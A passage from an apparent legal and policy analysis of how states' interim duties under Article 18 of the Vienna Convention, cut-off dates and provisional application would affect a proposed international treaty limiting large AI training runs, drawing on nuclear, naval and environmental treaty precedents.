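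The court annulled the import duty. It held that good faith before a treaty's entry into force is a rule of customary law, that Article 18 codifies it, and that the rule bound the Communities. But it based the annulment on principles of the EU's own legal order, and did not ask whether a duty on one company's gearboxes would defeat the purpose of the whole agreement, which would have been hard to show. Traders who knew when the agreement would take effect could legitimately expect no new measure that contradicted it, and the Council had knowingly created two conflicting rules. The Council had also backdated the issue of the official journal that published the duty. The issue was dated December 31, but the public could not get it in all the official languages until the afternoon of January 11.

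The judgment is only a partial exception to Rydberg's finding. The court already had authority over the institution whose act it was reviewing, and the company that brought the case had a right to sue. The approvals were complete and the starting date was fixed, which is not the case for a signatory waiting for a Senate vote. The court also compared the duty with a precise ban on tariffs that private companies could rely on once the agreement was in force. An AI treaty would mostly restrict companies, so few of them would sue to make their government respect it early.

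### What a rival could do about it

With no court available, the injured state has to judge for itself whether the duty was breached. It would probably begin with a diplomatic protest, which takes little effort and puts its interpretation of the duty on record. The other state may respond with an explanation, such as evidence that a suspicious site is only serving customers. But a protest detailed enough to be hard to deny can reveal how the injured state got its information.

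States may also take unfriendly steps that are lawful without proof of a breach, such as canceling talks, refusing visas or tightening export controls that no treaty forbids. These steps are a limited threat between the United States and China because both already use them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 for reasons unconnected with any AI treaty, and a signatory already under such controls has less to lose.

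#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a promise in a trade agreement, but that the law excuses because it answers another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set these main conditions:

- The other state must really have committed a breach. A state that gets this wrong is itself responsible for a violation.
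- The measure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- It must be proportionate to the injury.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

Uncertainty over what "defeat" means makes it risky to rely on the first condition. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because a training run may cause no measurable injury until long afterwards. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube, even though Hungary had first broken its treaty obligations by abandoning a joint dam project.

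The MIRI draft goes further than countermeasures. It would have parties accept in advance that others may sabotage or even bomb their data centers, as a last resort, to stop the development of superintelligence. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories have not accepted this. A military strike before then would come under the UN Charter's general ban on force, and the attacker would have to argue that it was acting in self-defense.

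#### Matching and refusing to ratify

If one of two leading AI states carries on training, the other will most likely do the same. If Article 18 permits the first state's run, it also permits the second's. If it prohibits both, the second state could try to justify its run as a countermeasure, but the run would not fit the definition well. Its purpose would be to keep up with the rival rather than to make the rival comply, and it could not be fully reversed, because deleting the model would not erase what the engineers had learned.

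Refusing to ratify avoids these legal problems. No state has to ratify, and senators who suspect China of cheating can vote against a treaty without meeting an international standard of proof. If the treaty requires both countries to ratify, that refusal alone keeps it out of force.

Both threats work only against a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race. A government that signed to slow its rival down or to gain time loses little if the treaty collapses. A state that carries out either threat also gives up the treaty, so the other side may doubt that it would do so over a single training run.

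The less likely a secret training run is to be detected, the stronger the response must be to deter it. Let *g* be what a signatory expects to gain from such a run, *p* the chance that its rival finds out, and *c* what the signatory would lose if that happened. On self-interest alone, the signatory has reason to hold back only if *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. If the rival would discover one such run in five, the loss must be more than five times the gain. A government that believes the next model could give it a lasting lead will estimate *g* as very high.

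Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI treaty that is in force, mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. He assumes that they cannot shut down each other's chips and that other material penalties would be minor. Reputation is valuable, he adds, only if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. Between signature and entry into force, a government accused of bad faith can also say that it read Article 18 differently, and respectable scholars would support its reading.

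Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and sets a lower standard, under which cheating should be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government would sensibly choose to comply. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a future pact with agreed warning signs and specified points at which developers must slow down. The interim duty has neither, and for training runs it falls well short of Wagman's standard.

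### Leaving by letter

A signatory that wants to train openly can first end its duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, which is all Article 18 requires. In 2019 the Trump administration did this by writing to the UN Secretary-General that the United States would not join the Arms Trade Treaty and so had no legal obligations from its signature. The George W. Bush administration relied on repeated public statements that it would not take part in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and never sent a similar letter.

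Rydberg thinks a state must express its intention not to join with some formality and through a sufficiently public channel. A secret training run would not count, and a president's hostile remark at a rally might not either, but a note to the depositary would be enough. In Rydberg's view the duty ends on the day the depositary receives the note, even if the other signatories learn of it later. At the Vienna conference the French delegation suggested that defeating a treaty's purpose was the most obvious way for a state to show that it would not join, but critics pointed out that this would make the article pointless.

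A signatory could send a note saying that it does not intend to join the treaty and approve a record training run the same day. It would keep its chips and could go on training with them. To withdraw from the MIRI agreement, a party would have to give 12 months' notice and state that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months it would also have to send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them under supervision. Even the four months' notice that Finke recommends is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

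A state that has already ratified cannot end its duty by letter, but if its only important partner withdrew, it could argue that the treaty would never enter into force and that its own duty had lapsed. For a signatory that has not ratified, a letter ends the duty only from then on. A signatory that secretly trained a model before sending its letter would still have breached the duty if the training run was serious enough, but the letter would leave the other side with little to bargain over.

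### Whether an unenforceable duty still helps

International lawyers can fairly point out that governments follow many rules that no court enforces. Legal advisers warn ministers against actions the ministers would have to defend in public, and officials who favor restraint can cite the duty when arguing with colleagues. After the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several governments, including China's and Russia's, to say that the United States would still respect its obligations as a signatory.

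Russia also took the duty seriously enough to renounce it formally. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but never entered into force. Rydberg recounts that in June 2002, a day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound to refrain from acts that would deprive START II of its purpose.

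Neither episode shows that the duty held back a government that badly wanted to act. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, four years before it signed the test ban, and Russia dropped its duty as soon as it wanted to. The Russian case does suggest a more modest benefit. A state that cares about acting lawfully has to announce that it is leaving, which warns its rival. That could matter for conduct that everyone will see anyway, such as the sale of a chip production line, but it does much less against a secret training run.

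Expectations also help only if both governments share them. Suppose American officials sign the MIRI text believing that one more run above 10^24 FLOP is lawful, while Chinese officials believe that signing already prohibits such runs. An American company trains a model, China sees this as bad faith and lets its own companies resume, and the Senate then hears that China is racing ahead. On Rydberg's reading of Article 18, neither country has necessarily breached any obligation, but the treaty could still lose the votes it needed.

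## Rushing before the limits apply, and cut-off dates that remove the gain

A government can have good reason to train AI models between signing and entry into force even if it trusts its rival. When a treaty will ban an activity from a known date but let everyone keep what they already have, each signatory gains by doing more of it before then, just as drivers gain by filling their tanks before a fuel tax rises.

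### The exemption for existing models

The MIRI draft creates this incentive through its 10^23 FLOP cap on "post-training", which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Neither this rule nor any article in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website requires the owner to give up the model. A signatory that finished a 10^27 FLOP model the day before entry into force could therefore keep using it, provided the model was not superintelligent, and could train it further within the cap.

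The cap on further training is only one ten-thousandth of the compute used in such a model's original run, and anything above 10^22 FLOP still needs the inspectors' approval. But the draft applies its limits to each training run and has no rule for adding successive runs together. An owner could split a year's work into dozens of runs just under 10^22 FLOP and argue that none of them even had to be reported.

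A developer that missed the deadline would do much worse. If its half-trained model counted as one created before entry into force, the developer could add only 10^23 FLOP to it. By finishing a day late, it could lose almost the whole second half of a 10^27 FLOP run, which is a strong reason to hurry and perhaps to put off safety tests.

The exemption would be valuable because nobody could lawfully train a competitor to the exempt model afterwards. A 10^27 FLOP run is a thousand times the draft's main cap. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, they would take about 6.3 years (log 1,000 / log 3) to make up that difference, and the draft restricts the research that would improve them.

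Scher and colleagues tolerate old models because the parameters of many are already public. That reason does not apply to a model that a company trains between signing and entry into force and keeps on its own servers.

### Two signatories and a 10^27 FLOP run

Suppose countries A and B have signed the MIRI draft and expect it to enter into force in ten months. Each has a site with 100,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in just under four months. Each can wait or train. The following values are invented, but they show how the choice works:

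- A country that has such a model when the other does not gains 5 points, and the other loses 5. If both have one, neither gains or loses.
- Training costs the country that does it 1 point.
- Each model creates a danger that costs both countries 1 point.

If the owner must delete the model when the treaty takes effect, a lead is worth less. Suppose it is worth 1 point instead of 5. It keeps that 1 point because the owner has used the model for a few months and its engineers remember what they learned.

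| Rule at entry into force | Both wait | Only A trains | Only B trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the model | A 0, B 0 | A +3, B −6 | A −6, B +3 | A −3, B −3 |
| The owner deletes the model | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B −2 | A −2, B −1 | A −3, B −3 |

When owners can keep their models, A does better by training, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 3 instead of 0, and if B trains, A gets −3 instead of −6. B faces the same choice, so both train and end up worse off than if both had waited. Under the deletion rule, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

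In general, training is worthwhile when the value of a lead is greater than the cost of the run plus the danger the model creates for its owner, which total 2 points in this example. A deletion rule works only if it brings the value of the lead below that total.

But the treaty might never enter into force, in which case the owner would keep the model. Let *p* be the chance that the treaty takes effect and the owner deletes every copy. The expected value of a lead is 5 − 4*p*, which falls below 2 only if *p* is above 75 percent. If the chance of entry into force is 90 percent and the chance of honest deletion is 80 percent, *p* is 72 percent and both countries would still train. Honest deletion is hard to guarantee because the parameters of even a very large model fit on a few portable drives. A hidden copy would be less useful if inspectors controlled the large chip clusters needed to run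 it for many users.

Governments could instead seal the model, for example by encrypting the only copy with keys that both of them hold. Legislators might find this easier to accept than deletion, since safety researchers could reopen the model later. But if the owner could recover the model when the treaty collapsed, the owner would keep part of its lead and so have a reason to let the treaty collapse.

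Either rule would also become harder to enforce as the model gained users. A company with millions of paying customers would lobby for an exemption, and its government might well agree that the model had become too useful to delete.

### What governments did before earlier limits

#### High-yield nuclear tests, 1974 to 1976

The clearest rush came after the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed but before its limit took effect. On July 3, 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from March 31, 1976.

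American officials planned to carry out tests between the signing and the date the limit took effect. A few weeks before the signing, Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, passed on Nixon's conditions that a treaty not enter into force before January 1, 1976, and that officials draw up a program to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by then. In November, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 280* (1974) recorded that President Ford had given the highest national priority to tests scheduled before the limit took effect.

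The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1990) lists 12 tests above 200 kilotons between the signing and March 31, 1976, compared with seven in the five years from 1969 to 1973. All 12 took place after the start of May 1975, four of them in March 1976. The list gives most yields only as ranges, so it does not show how many tests fell between 150 and 200 kilotons. The rush raised the number of large tests but not their maximum size, since the largest American underground tests had taken place several years earlier.

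Military need does not explain the increase well. Timerbaev (2007), who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet side, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. The evidence of a Soviet rush is weaker. The largest Soviet underground test took place in September 1973, before the signing, although other large explosions followed until late 1975.

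None of the American tests violated the treaty, which expressly allowed them until the starting date. The treaty was still unratified when that date arrived, and it did not enter into force until 1990. In its *Notice to the Press* (1976), the White House nevertheless expected neither side to test above 150 kilotons while talks on a companion treaty continued, so the date in the text was the practical deadline for larger tests.

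#### French and Chinese tests, 1995 and 1996

France and China both tested nuclear weapons shortly before the comprehensive test ban opened for signature on September 24, 1996. Neither had signed the treaty yet, so Article 18 did not apply, and their tests are examples of rushing before signature rather than between signature and entry into force.

France is a stronger example of rushing than China. It had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series, after which France would sign the ban. France tested six times between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for maintaining its weapons by computer simulation. China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, the last time on July 29, the day before its own moratorium began. But it had been testing once or twice a year for some time, so it finished a program before the ban without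 obviously speeding it up.

#### The battleship *Mutsu*, 1921

On November 12, 1921, at the Washington naval conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the great naval powers scrap the large warships they were still building. His list included Japan's *Mutsu*, which the Americans considered unfinished. Japan replied that the ship had entered service on October 24 and refused to give it up.

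The construction time of *Mutsu* gives little sign of a rush, though writers sometimes describe a race to finish the ship before the conference. It took about 41 months to build, slightly longer than its sister ship *Nagato*. Japan had known since the summer that the conference was coming, but it did not know what Hughes would propose. The dispute over what "complete" meant ended with Japan keeping *Mutsu* and scrapping an older ship. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The conference also raised the tonnage ceilings Hughes had proposed by 5 percent, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for each of the two larger navies.

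#### The American halt of February 1922

The same treaty is the best evidence against expecting a rush. The United States signed it on February 6, 1922, and suspended work on its capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) two days later, about 18 months before the treaty entered into force on August 17, 1923. Britain had suspended work on four new battlecruisers in November 1921, within a week of Hughes's speech.

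Much of the difference between 1922 and 1976 comes from what each country could keep. In 1976, American weapon designers kept the data from every test they completed before the deadline. A shipyard that worked faster in 1922 gained nothing, because the treaty named the ships that each navy could retain. Money also mattered, because Congress wanted to cut naval spending after the First World War and might have welcomed the suspension whatever the treaty allowed.

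### Clauses that remove the gain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The treaty opened for signature 18 months after that date, so no country could gain the privileged status by testing between signature and entry into force. India tested in 1974 and still lacks that status.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used 1986 as its baseline year. It first froze most industrial countries' production and consumption at roughly that year's levels, then required cuts from there. A factory that doubled its output after the signing did not increase its country's allowance. The factory's owner could still stockpile the extra chemicals, so the baseline did not remove every gain from rushing.

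The protocol made an exception for unfinished factories. A country could add a plant's output to its 1986 baseline if the plant was under construction or contracted for before September 16, 1987, the day of signature. The country's legislation must also have provided for the plant before January 1, 1987, and the plant had to be complete by the end of 1990. The extra production could not raise national consumption above half a kilogram per person. The exception mainly suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new plants.

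The table adapts these clauses to an AI treaty signed in July 2027.

| Subject | Possible rule | Gain that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A model above the training cap is exempt only if its developer had finished training it and offered it to the public before January 1, 2027. At entry into force, owners must delete or seal all others | Use during the gap, and what the engineers learned |
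| Data centers | Each country's allowance is the AI computing capacity it was operating on January 1, 2027. It may add a site contracted before signature if a public permit predates January 1 and the site opens by the end of 2028 | Use of extra capacity until the allowance applies |
| Chip orders | Buyers may install chips they had ordered under binding contracts before January 1, 2027. At entry into force, they must put any others into monitored storage | Use of the chips during the gap |

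The rule for models removes the gain from rushing mainly through the duty to delete or seal. Negotiators could put an earlier date into the MIRI draft's definition of post-training, but a company that finished a model after that date could still use it. The Vienna Convention's rule on completed acts would protect the finished training run but would not prevent a treaty from regulating the model's possession or use after entry into force.

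Requiring a public release copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement of a nuclear explosion, which other countries could detect. But it could penalize a company for being cautious. If the company had finished a model in November 2026 and held it back for safety testing, it would lose the model, while a competitor that had released a similar one immediately would keep theirs.

The data center rule would go beyond the MIRI draft, which doesn't set national limits on total computing capacity. Negotiators would probably argue over the ceiling for unfinished sites. A per-person ceiling, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would favor China, which has about four times as many people as the United States. American negotiators would have reason to prefer a ceiling set as a percentage of existing capacity.

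The date of a chip order may be the easiest of the three to establish, because the seller also has records. A government that doubted a buyer's contract could compare it with the manufacturer's order book and production schedule. The rule would still have to exclude options to buy more chips later, or companies could reserve enormous quantities cheaply.

### Problems with choosing a date

#### Setting off the rush earlier

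A future cut-off date can encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent. In 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to base developing countries' allowances for HCFCs, a group of replacement chemicals, on their average use in 2009 and 2010. Governments therefore knew in advance that higher use in those two years would mean a higher allowance.

The end of a treaty can create the same problem. Finke warns that developers who expect a temporary limit to expire could prepare beforehand for a larger effort, and that negotiators might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations.

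A cut-off date that has already passed avoids this, but only if developers believe the date won't change. Suppose that in a negotiating session in March 2027, officials propose a cut-off of January 1, 2027. A company halfway through a giant training run may finish it and lobby for a later date. The *Mutsu* dispute suggests that this could work, because once Japan had the ship in service, the other powers found it easier to adjust the treaty than to make Japan scrap it.

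Governments could reduce the incentive to rush by announcing, when talks open, that no model finished after that day will qualify for an exemption. The announcement would be more convincing if each government also refused to approve exceptions for its own companies. Some incentive would remain, since a developer might still expect the talks to fail.

#### Proving when a model existed

It is harder for outsiders to verify when a training run finished than when a nuclear explosion occurred, which seismic stations detect, or when a battleship left port, which crowds can watch. Few outsiders see a training run finish, and a developer can alter the date on a file. A model with detailed knowledge of events from March 2027 must have been trained after they happened, but a model without that knowledge may have been trained just as recently.

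A developer can prove that a model existed by a certain date if it gives a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from all the model's parameters. The developer need not reveal the model, and inspectors can later check that a file matches the fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the parameters produces a different code, so the check would also show whether anyone had trained the model since.

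Fingerprints work badly for past cut-off dates because developers cannot deposit them retroactively. Negotiators could require deposits on the day talks open, which would make that day the natural cut-off. For an earlier date, they would have to rely on public releases, customers' records and electricity bills, and would probably misjudge some models that companies had used only internally.

Contracts for data centers and chips can also be backdated. The Montreal Protocol required that national legislation had already provided for a plant, which is hard to fake because a government cannot easily invent an old public law. A published building permit or an approved grid connection could provide similar proof for a data center.

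#### Fixing the leader's advantage

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date permanently divided countries into five recognized nuclear-weapon states and all the others, a division India has long called discriminatory. A cut-off date set in the past for AI models would favor whichever country was ahead on that date. If the United States leads by seven months, as Finke assumes, it would keep a better model than any China could keep or, under the MIRI cap, lawfully train.

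China would therefore have reason to demand a later date, which would bring back the rush, or to reject exemptions for the most powerful models. Negotiators could instead limit the exemption to models trained with no more compute than both countries had already used in a single run. If China's largest run before the cut-off had used 10^26 FLOP and America's 10^27, both countries could keep models trained with up to 10^26 FLOP and would have to seal anything larger. Equal compute may not mean equal capability, since one country may get more from each operation, but this rule would remove the gain from a last giant run and most of the American lead.

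American companies would object that they were giving up more than their Chinese competitors. Hughes made a similarly unequal offer in 1921, when he proposed that the United States abandon 15 capital ships it was already building in return for firm limits on the British and Japanese navies. Those ships would have given the United States the most powerful fleet in the world.

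## Ways to make restraint start at signature

A cut-off date reduces what developers can gain by rushing, but it does not stop them from training models while governments wait to ratify. Governments that want restraint from the day they sign have to promise it explicitly, because the interim duty is vague and hard to enforce. Diplomats have tried several approaches, mostly in nuclear and chemical arms control. Some bring part of a treaty into effect early, some rely on political promises, and one only prepares the inspectors.

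### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in another way, such as an exchange of letters. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) is only advisory, but it explains provisional application in detail. States that apply a rule provisionally are legally bound to perform it in good faith and are responsible under international law if they break it. If states applied an AI treaty's cap provisionally, a complaint about a training run would depend on the cap's wording instead of the meaning of "defeat" in Article 18.

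Provisional application can begin at signature, on a fixed date, or when a state gives notice. The EU and Britain signed their post-Brexit trade agreement on December 30, 2020, and began applying it two days later, four months before it entered into force. Willing states can also go ahead without a reluctant one. For years Russia delayed a protocol meant to speed up the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2009 the other members agreed in Madrid that any state could apply parts of the protocol provisionally, and ten did so, including Germany and Britain.

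Unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The International Law Commission decided against a standard notice period, so a state can leave at once unless the negotiators have written one in. Leaving does not cancel obligations the state has already incurred. A state may also stop for other reasons, such as a serious breach of the provisional rules by another signatory, in which case it could suspend them toward that country alone.

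#### Choosing which rules to apply early

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 lets a state declare that it will provisionally apply the central ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. The declaration does not cover the separate duty to destroy existing stocks. A state can make it only when it ratifies or otherwise consents to be bound, so this option is not open to states that have only signed.

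The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, corrected this by letting a state declare at signature that it will apply two articles provisionally. One prohibits certain transfers, and the other requires governments to assess the risks of an export. Under both treaties, however, a government that wants to keep its freedom can choose not to make the declaration.

New START gave neither country that choice. A part of its protocol took effect for both the United States and Russia when they signed on April 8, 2010. From that day, each country had to:

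- send the other, within 45 days, diagrams of the sites that inspectors would later visit;
- give notice of long-range missile launches and of major exercises with heavy bombers;
- leave the other side's satellites and similar monitoring systems alone;
- take part in a joint commission where either could raise questions about compliance.

The limits on warheads and launchers did not apply yet, and neither country had to dismantle anything. Inspections could begin only 60 days after entry into force. START I had expired in December 2009, so neither country's inspectors could visit the other's nuclear bases for 16 months. The two countries still shared some information during that time under provisional application.

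An AI treaty could follow this example by requiring states, from signature, to list large data centers and give notice of large training runs. But the New START provisions dealt with the governments' own missiles, maps and messages. Private companies hold most of the equivalent information about AI, so each government would first need the power to demand it from them.

#### Syria in 2013

Syria's case shows how quickly provisional application can work. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On September 14, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would bind it 30 days later, and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally in the meantime.

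The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, acted on Syria's promise. Its executive council adopted *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) on September 27. The decision gave Syria seven days to supply a fuller account of its weapons and facilities and ordered inspections to start by October 1. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by November 1 and eliminate all its chemical weapons material in the first half of 2014. Inspectors could enter any site in the country, and OPCW staff had to report to the council every month. If they reported a delay, the council would meet within 24 hours.

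The legal basis was doubtful. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and negotiators had never discussed one. According to the International Law Commission, a state's own declaration is enough only if the other states expressly accept it, and silence does not count as acceptance. In Syria's case nobody objected, and the council then treated the convention as taking effect immediately. It stated that its decision set no precedent.

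Syria disabled its declared production equipment by the deadline, and the last of its declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. But the declaration was incomplete, and the inspections, though early and very intrusive, missed weapons Syria had not declared. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017.

Provisional application brought the start of inspections forward by only about two weeks, from mid-October to October 1. The OPCW could move that fast because it had existed for 16 years and already employed trained inspectors. Syria also had an unusual reason to cooperate, which was to avoid an attack. A new AI treaty would have no such organization at signature, and its leading signatories would be much harder to threaten.

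#### Constitutional limits

Provisional application can let a government take on obligations before its legislature has voted. The International Law Commission warns against using it to bypass domestic procedures, but governments sometimes apply treaties this way for a very long time. Some commodity agreements never entered into force, and states kept extending them provisionally past their original end dates.

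Several Latin American countries, including Brazil and Colombia, rejected Article 25, which allows provisional application, when they joined the Vienna Convention. Colombia explained that under its constitution only its congress could approve a treaty. US presidents use provisional application within the powers they already have. The United States provisionally applied a 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining, but had to give up its provisional seat in the International Seabed Authority in 1998 because the Senate had not approved the agreement.

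A state also cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a promise to apply a treaty provisionally. It could treat its consent as invalid only if giving it had broken a fundamental domestic rule in a way that was obvious to other states. If a US president agreed to apply a training cap from signature, without a statute to stop private training runs above it, the country could therefore be in breach as soon as one company exceeded the cap.

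Negotiators can make provisional application subject to domestic law. Free trade agreements between European Free Trade Association states, such as Switzerland and Norway, and other countries often allow provisional application if a state's "constitutional requirements permit". A similar clause in the Energy Charter Treaty was disputed in the Yukos arbitration, in which the tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion, one of the largest awards in history.

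#### The Yukos dispute

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 but never ratified it. Under Article 45, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". After the Russian tax authorities drove the oil company Yukos toward bankruptcy, its main shareholders began arbitration against Russia in 2005.

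Russia argued that the clause required each article of the treaty to pass the test separately. Russian law did not let private investors take disputes like this one to international arbitration, so in Russia's view the arbitration article had never applied. The shareholders replied that the test concerned the principle of provisional application, so if Russian law allowed a treaty to apply before ratification, the entire treaty applied.

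The arbitrators sided with the shareholders in 2009 and in 2014 awarded them about $50 billion. A Dutch court accepted Russia's reading and set the award aside in 2016. An appeals court restored it in 2020, adopting a third reading under which a signatory could decline to apply an article provisionally only if its domestic law ruled that out. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in 2021 and dismissed Russia's last appeal in October 2025. Settling what Russia's signature had committed it to took 20 years, and Russia still refused to pay.

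Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it would not join the Energy Charter Treaty, and its provisional application ended two months later. But Article 45 protects investments made before that date for another 20 years. Drafters can therefore make some provisional obligations continue after a state leaves, even when leaving is easy.

An AI treaty could avoid most of the Yukos argument by naming the articles that apply from signature and requiring each state to list, when it signs, any that its domestic law prevents it from applying. Other signatories would then know which articles each state will apply before they rely on its restraint.

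### A standstill

In a standstill, states promise that between signature and entry into force they will not do anything the treaty will later forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise for SALT I, their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear forces. SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers. The two countries signed both on May 26, 1972.

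The American and Soviet negotiators had already settled the standstill by then, in an exchange recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). On May 6 the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said his side was prepared to proceed on the basis that both countries would observe the obligations of the two agreements from the date of signature. The Americans agreed in principle on May 20, but said they understood this to mean that, until ratification, neither side would take any action that the agreements would prohibit once in force. The Soviet delegation accepted this understanding.

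The American reply is narrower than Semenov's statement because it covers only prohibited actions, whereas his statement could also have covered duties to act, such as dismantling equipment. Like Article 18, the reply only limits what states may do, but it applies the treaty's own rules instead of the test of object and purpose. Under the same wording, a signatory of the MIRI draft could not carry out even one training run above 10^24 FLOP.

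Either side could end the standstill by notifying the other that it did not intend to go ahead with ratification or approval. It did not have to give reasons or wait for any period to pass. Without such a notice, the standstill would continue however long ratification took.

It is less clear whether the exchange was legally binding. The heads of the two delegations initialed a set of "agreed statements", but the standstill appears separately, among the "common understandings" the delegations reached by exchanging statements. Either government could have argued that the standstill was only a political promise, but neither had much need to, because both agreements entered into force on October 3, 1972, a little over four months after signature.

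The United States stopped building an anti-missile site at Malmstrom in Montana shortly after the signing, more than two months before the Senate voted on the treaty. The rest of the standstill was easy to keep. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, published by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, the Interim Agreement banned starting new land-based launchers only after July 1, 1972, and let each side finish those under active construction at signature. Missile silos also take a long time to build, and the digging is visible to satellites. SALT I mostly froze forces at existing levels, so observing it early required far less sacrifice than immediately halting training above the MIRI cap would.

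### An agreed definition of "defeat"

States can also leave Article 18 as it stands and agree on which acts it forbids. The five recognized nuclear powers did this on September 15, 2016, when they stated that any nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Eight days later, the UN Security Council took note of the statement in *Resolution 2310 (2016)*.

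The statement removes the argument over how much harm an act must do before it defeats a treaty. An AI treaty could include a similar list of acts, such as publicly releasing the weights of a model above the training threshold or exporting a chip production line to a country that has not signed. The list would take effect at signature, along with the interim duty, and would lapse for any state that ended its duty by letter. Drafters would have to make clear that the list is not complete, or a signatory could argue that anything missing from it is allowed.

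The statement is not evidence that such a definition restrains anyone, because all five powers had stopped testing by the summer of 1996, two decades before they made it. The statement also gave the treaty no new means of enforcement. The UN Security Council stressed in the same resolution that national promises not to test lack "the same permanent and legally binding effect" as the treaty's entry into force.

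A list also shifts disputes to the meaning of its terms. The United States conducts "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives put plutonium under pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It maintains that these do not violate the test ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. An AI list would raise similar questions, such as whether several small training runs on one model count as a single large run.

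The proposal also met opposition in the Senate, which had rejected the test ban in 1999. At a hearing on September 7, 2016, Republican senators accused the Obama administration of using the United Nations to get around them (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution*, 2017). An AI treaty could lessen this objection by putting the definition in the text sent to the Senate, although the definition would still apply before the vote.

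Ten years later, the restraint itself looks less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. In September 2026, *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time") (Kommersant, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper, said the current American administration's approach had put the voluntary halt in doubt.

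### Political promises

Governments can also promise restraint without making it legally binding. This is usually the fastest method, because leaders can make the promise by announcement, but they can also withdraw it that way.

#### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would begin on October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Both countries hurried to test before the talks. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks and finished on October 30. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

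The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, had no treaty and no agreed inspections. Each government stated its own terms, which changed as the talks continued. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

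On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet weapon designers must have started during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing within weeks, but it had prepared less and began with small underground explosions.

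The nuclear test moratorium had lasted 34 months. Everyone could detect the large tests that ended it, but other governments could not see the preparations for them. In March 1962 President Kennedy cited those secret preparations as a reason "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

A promise to pause large training runs would have the same weakness. A company could collect the data, write the code and connect the chips during the pause, then start its run on the day the promise ended. To prevent this, the promise would have to cover preparations too, which are even harder to detect than training.

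#### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

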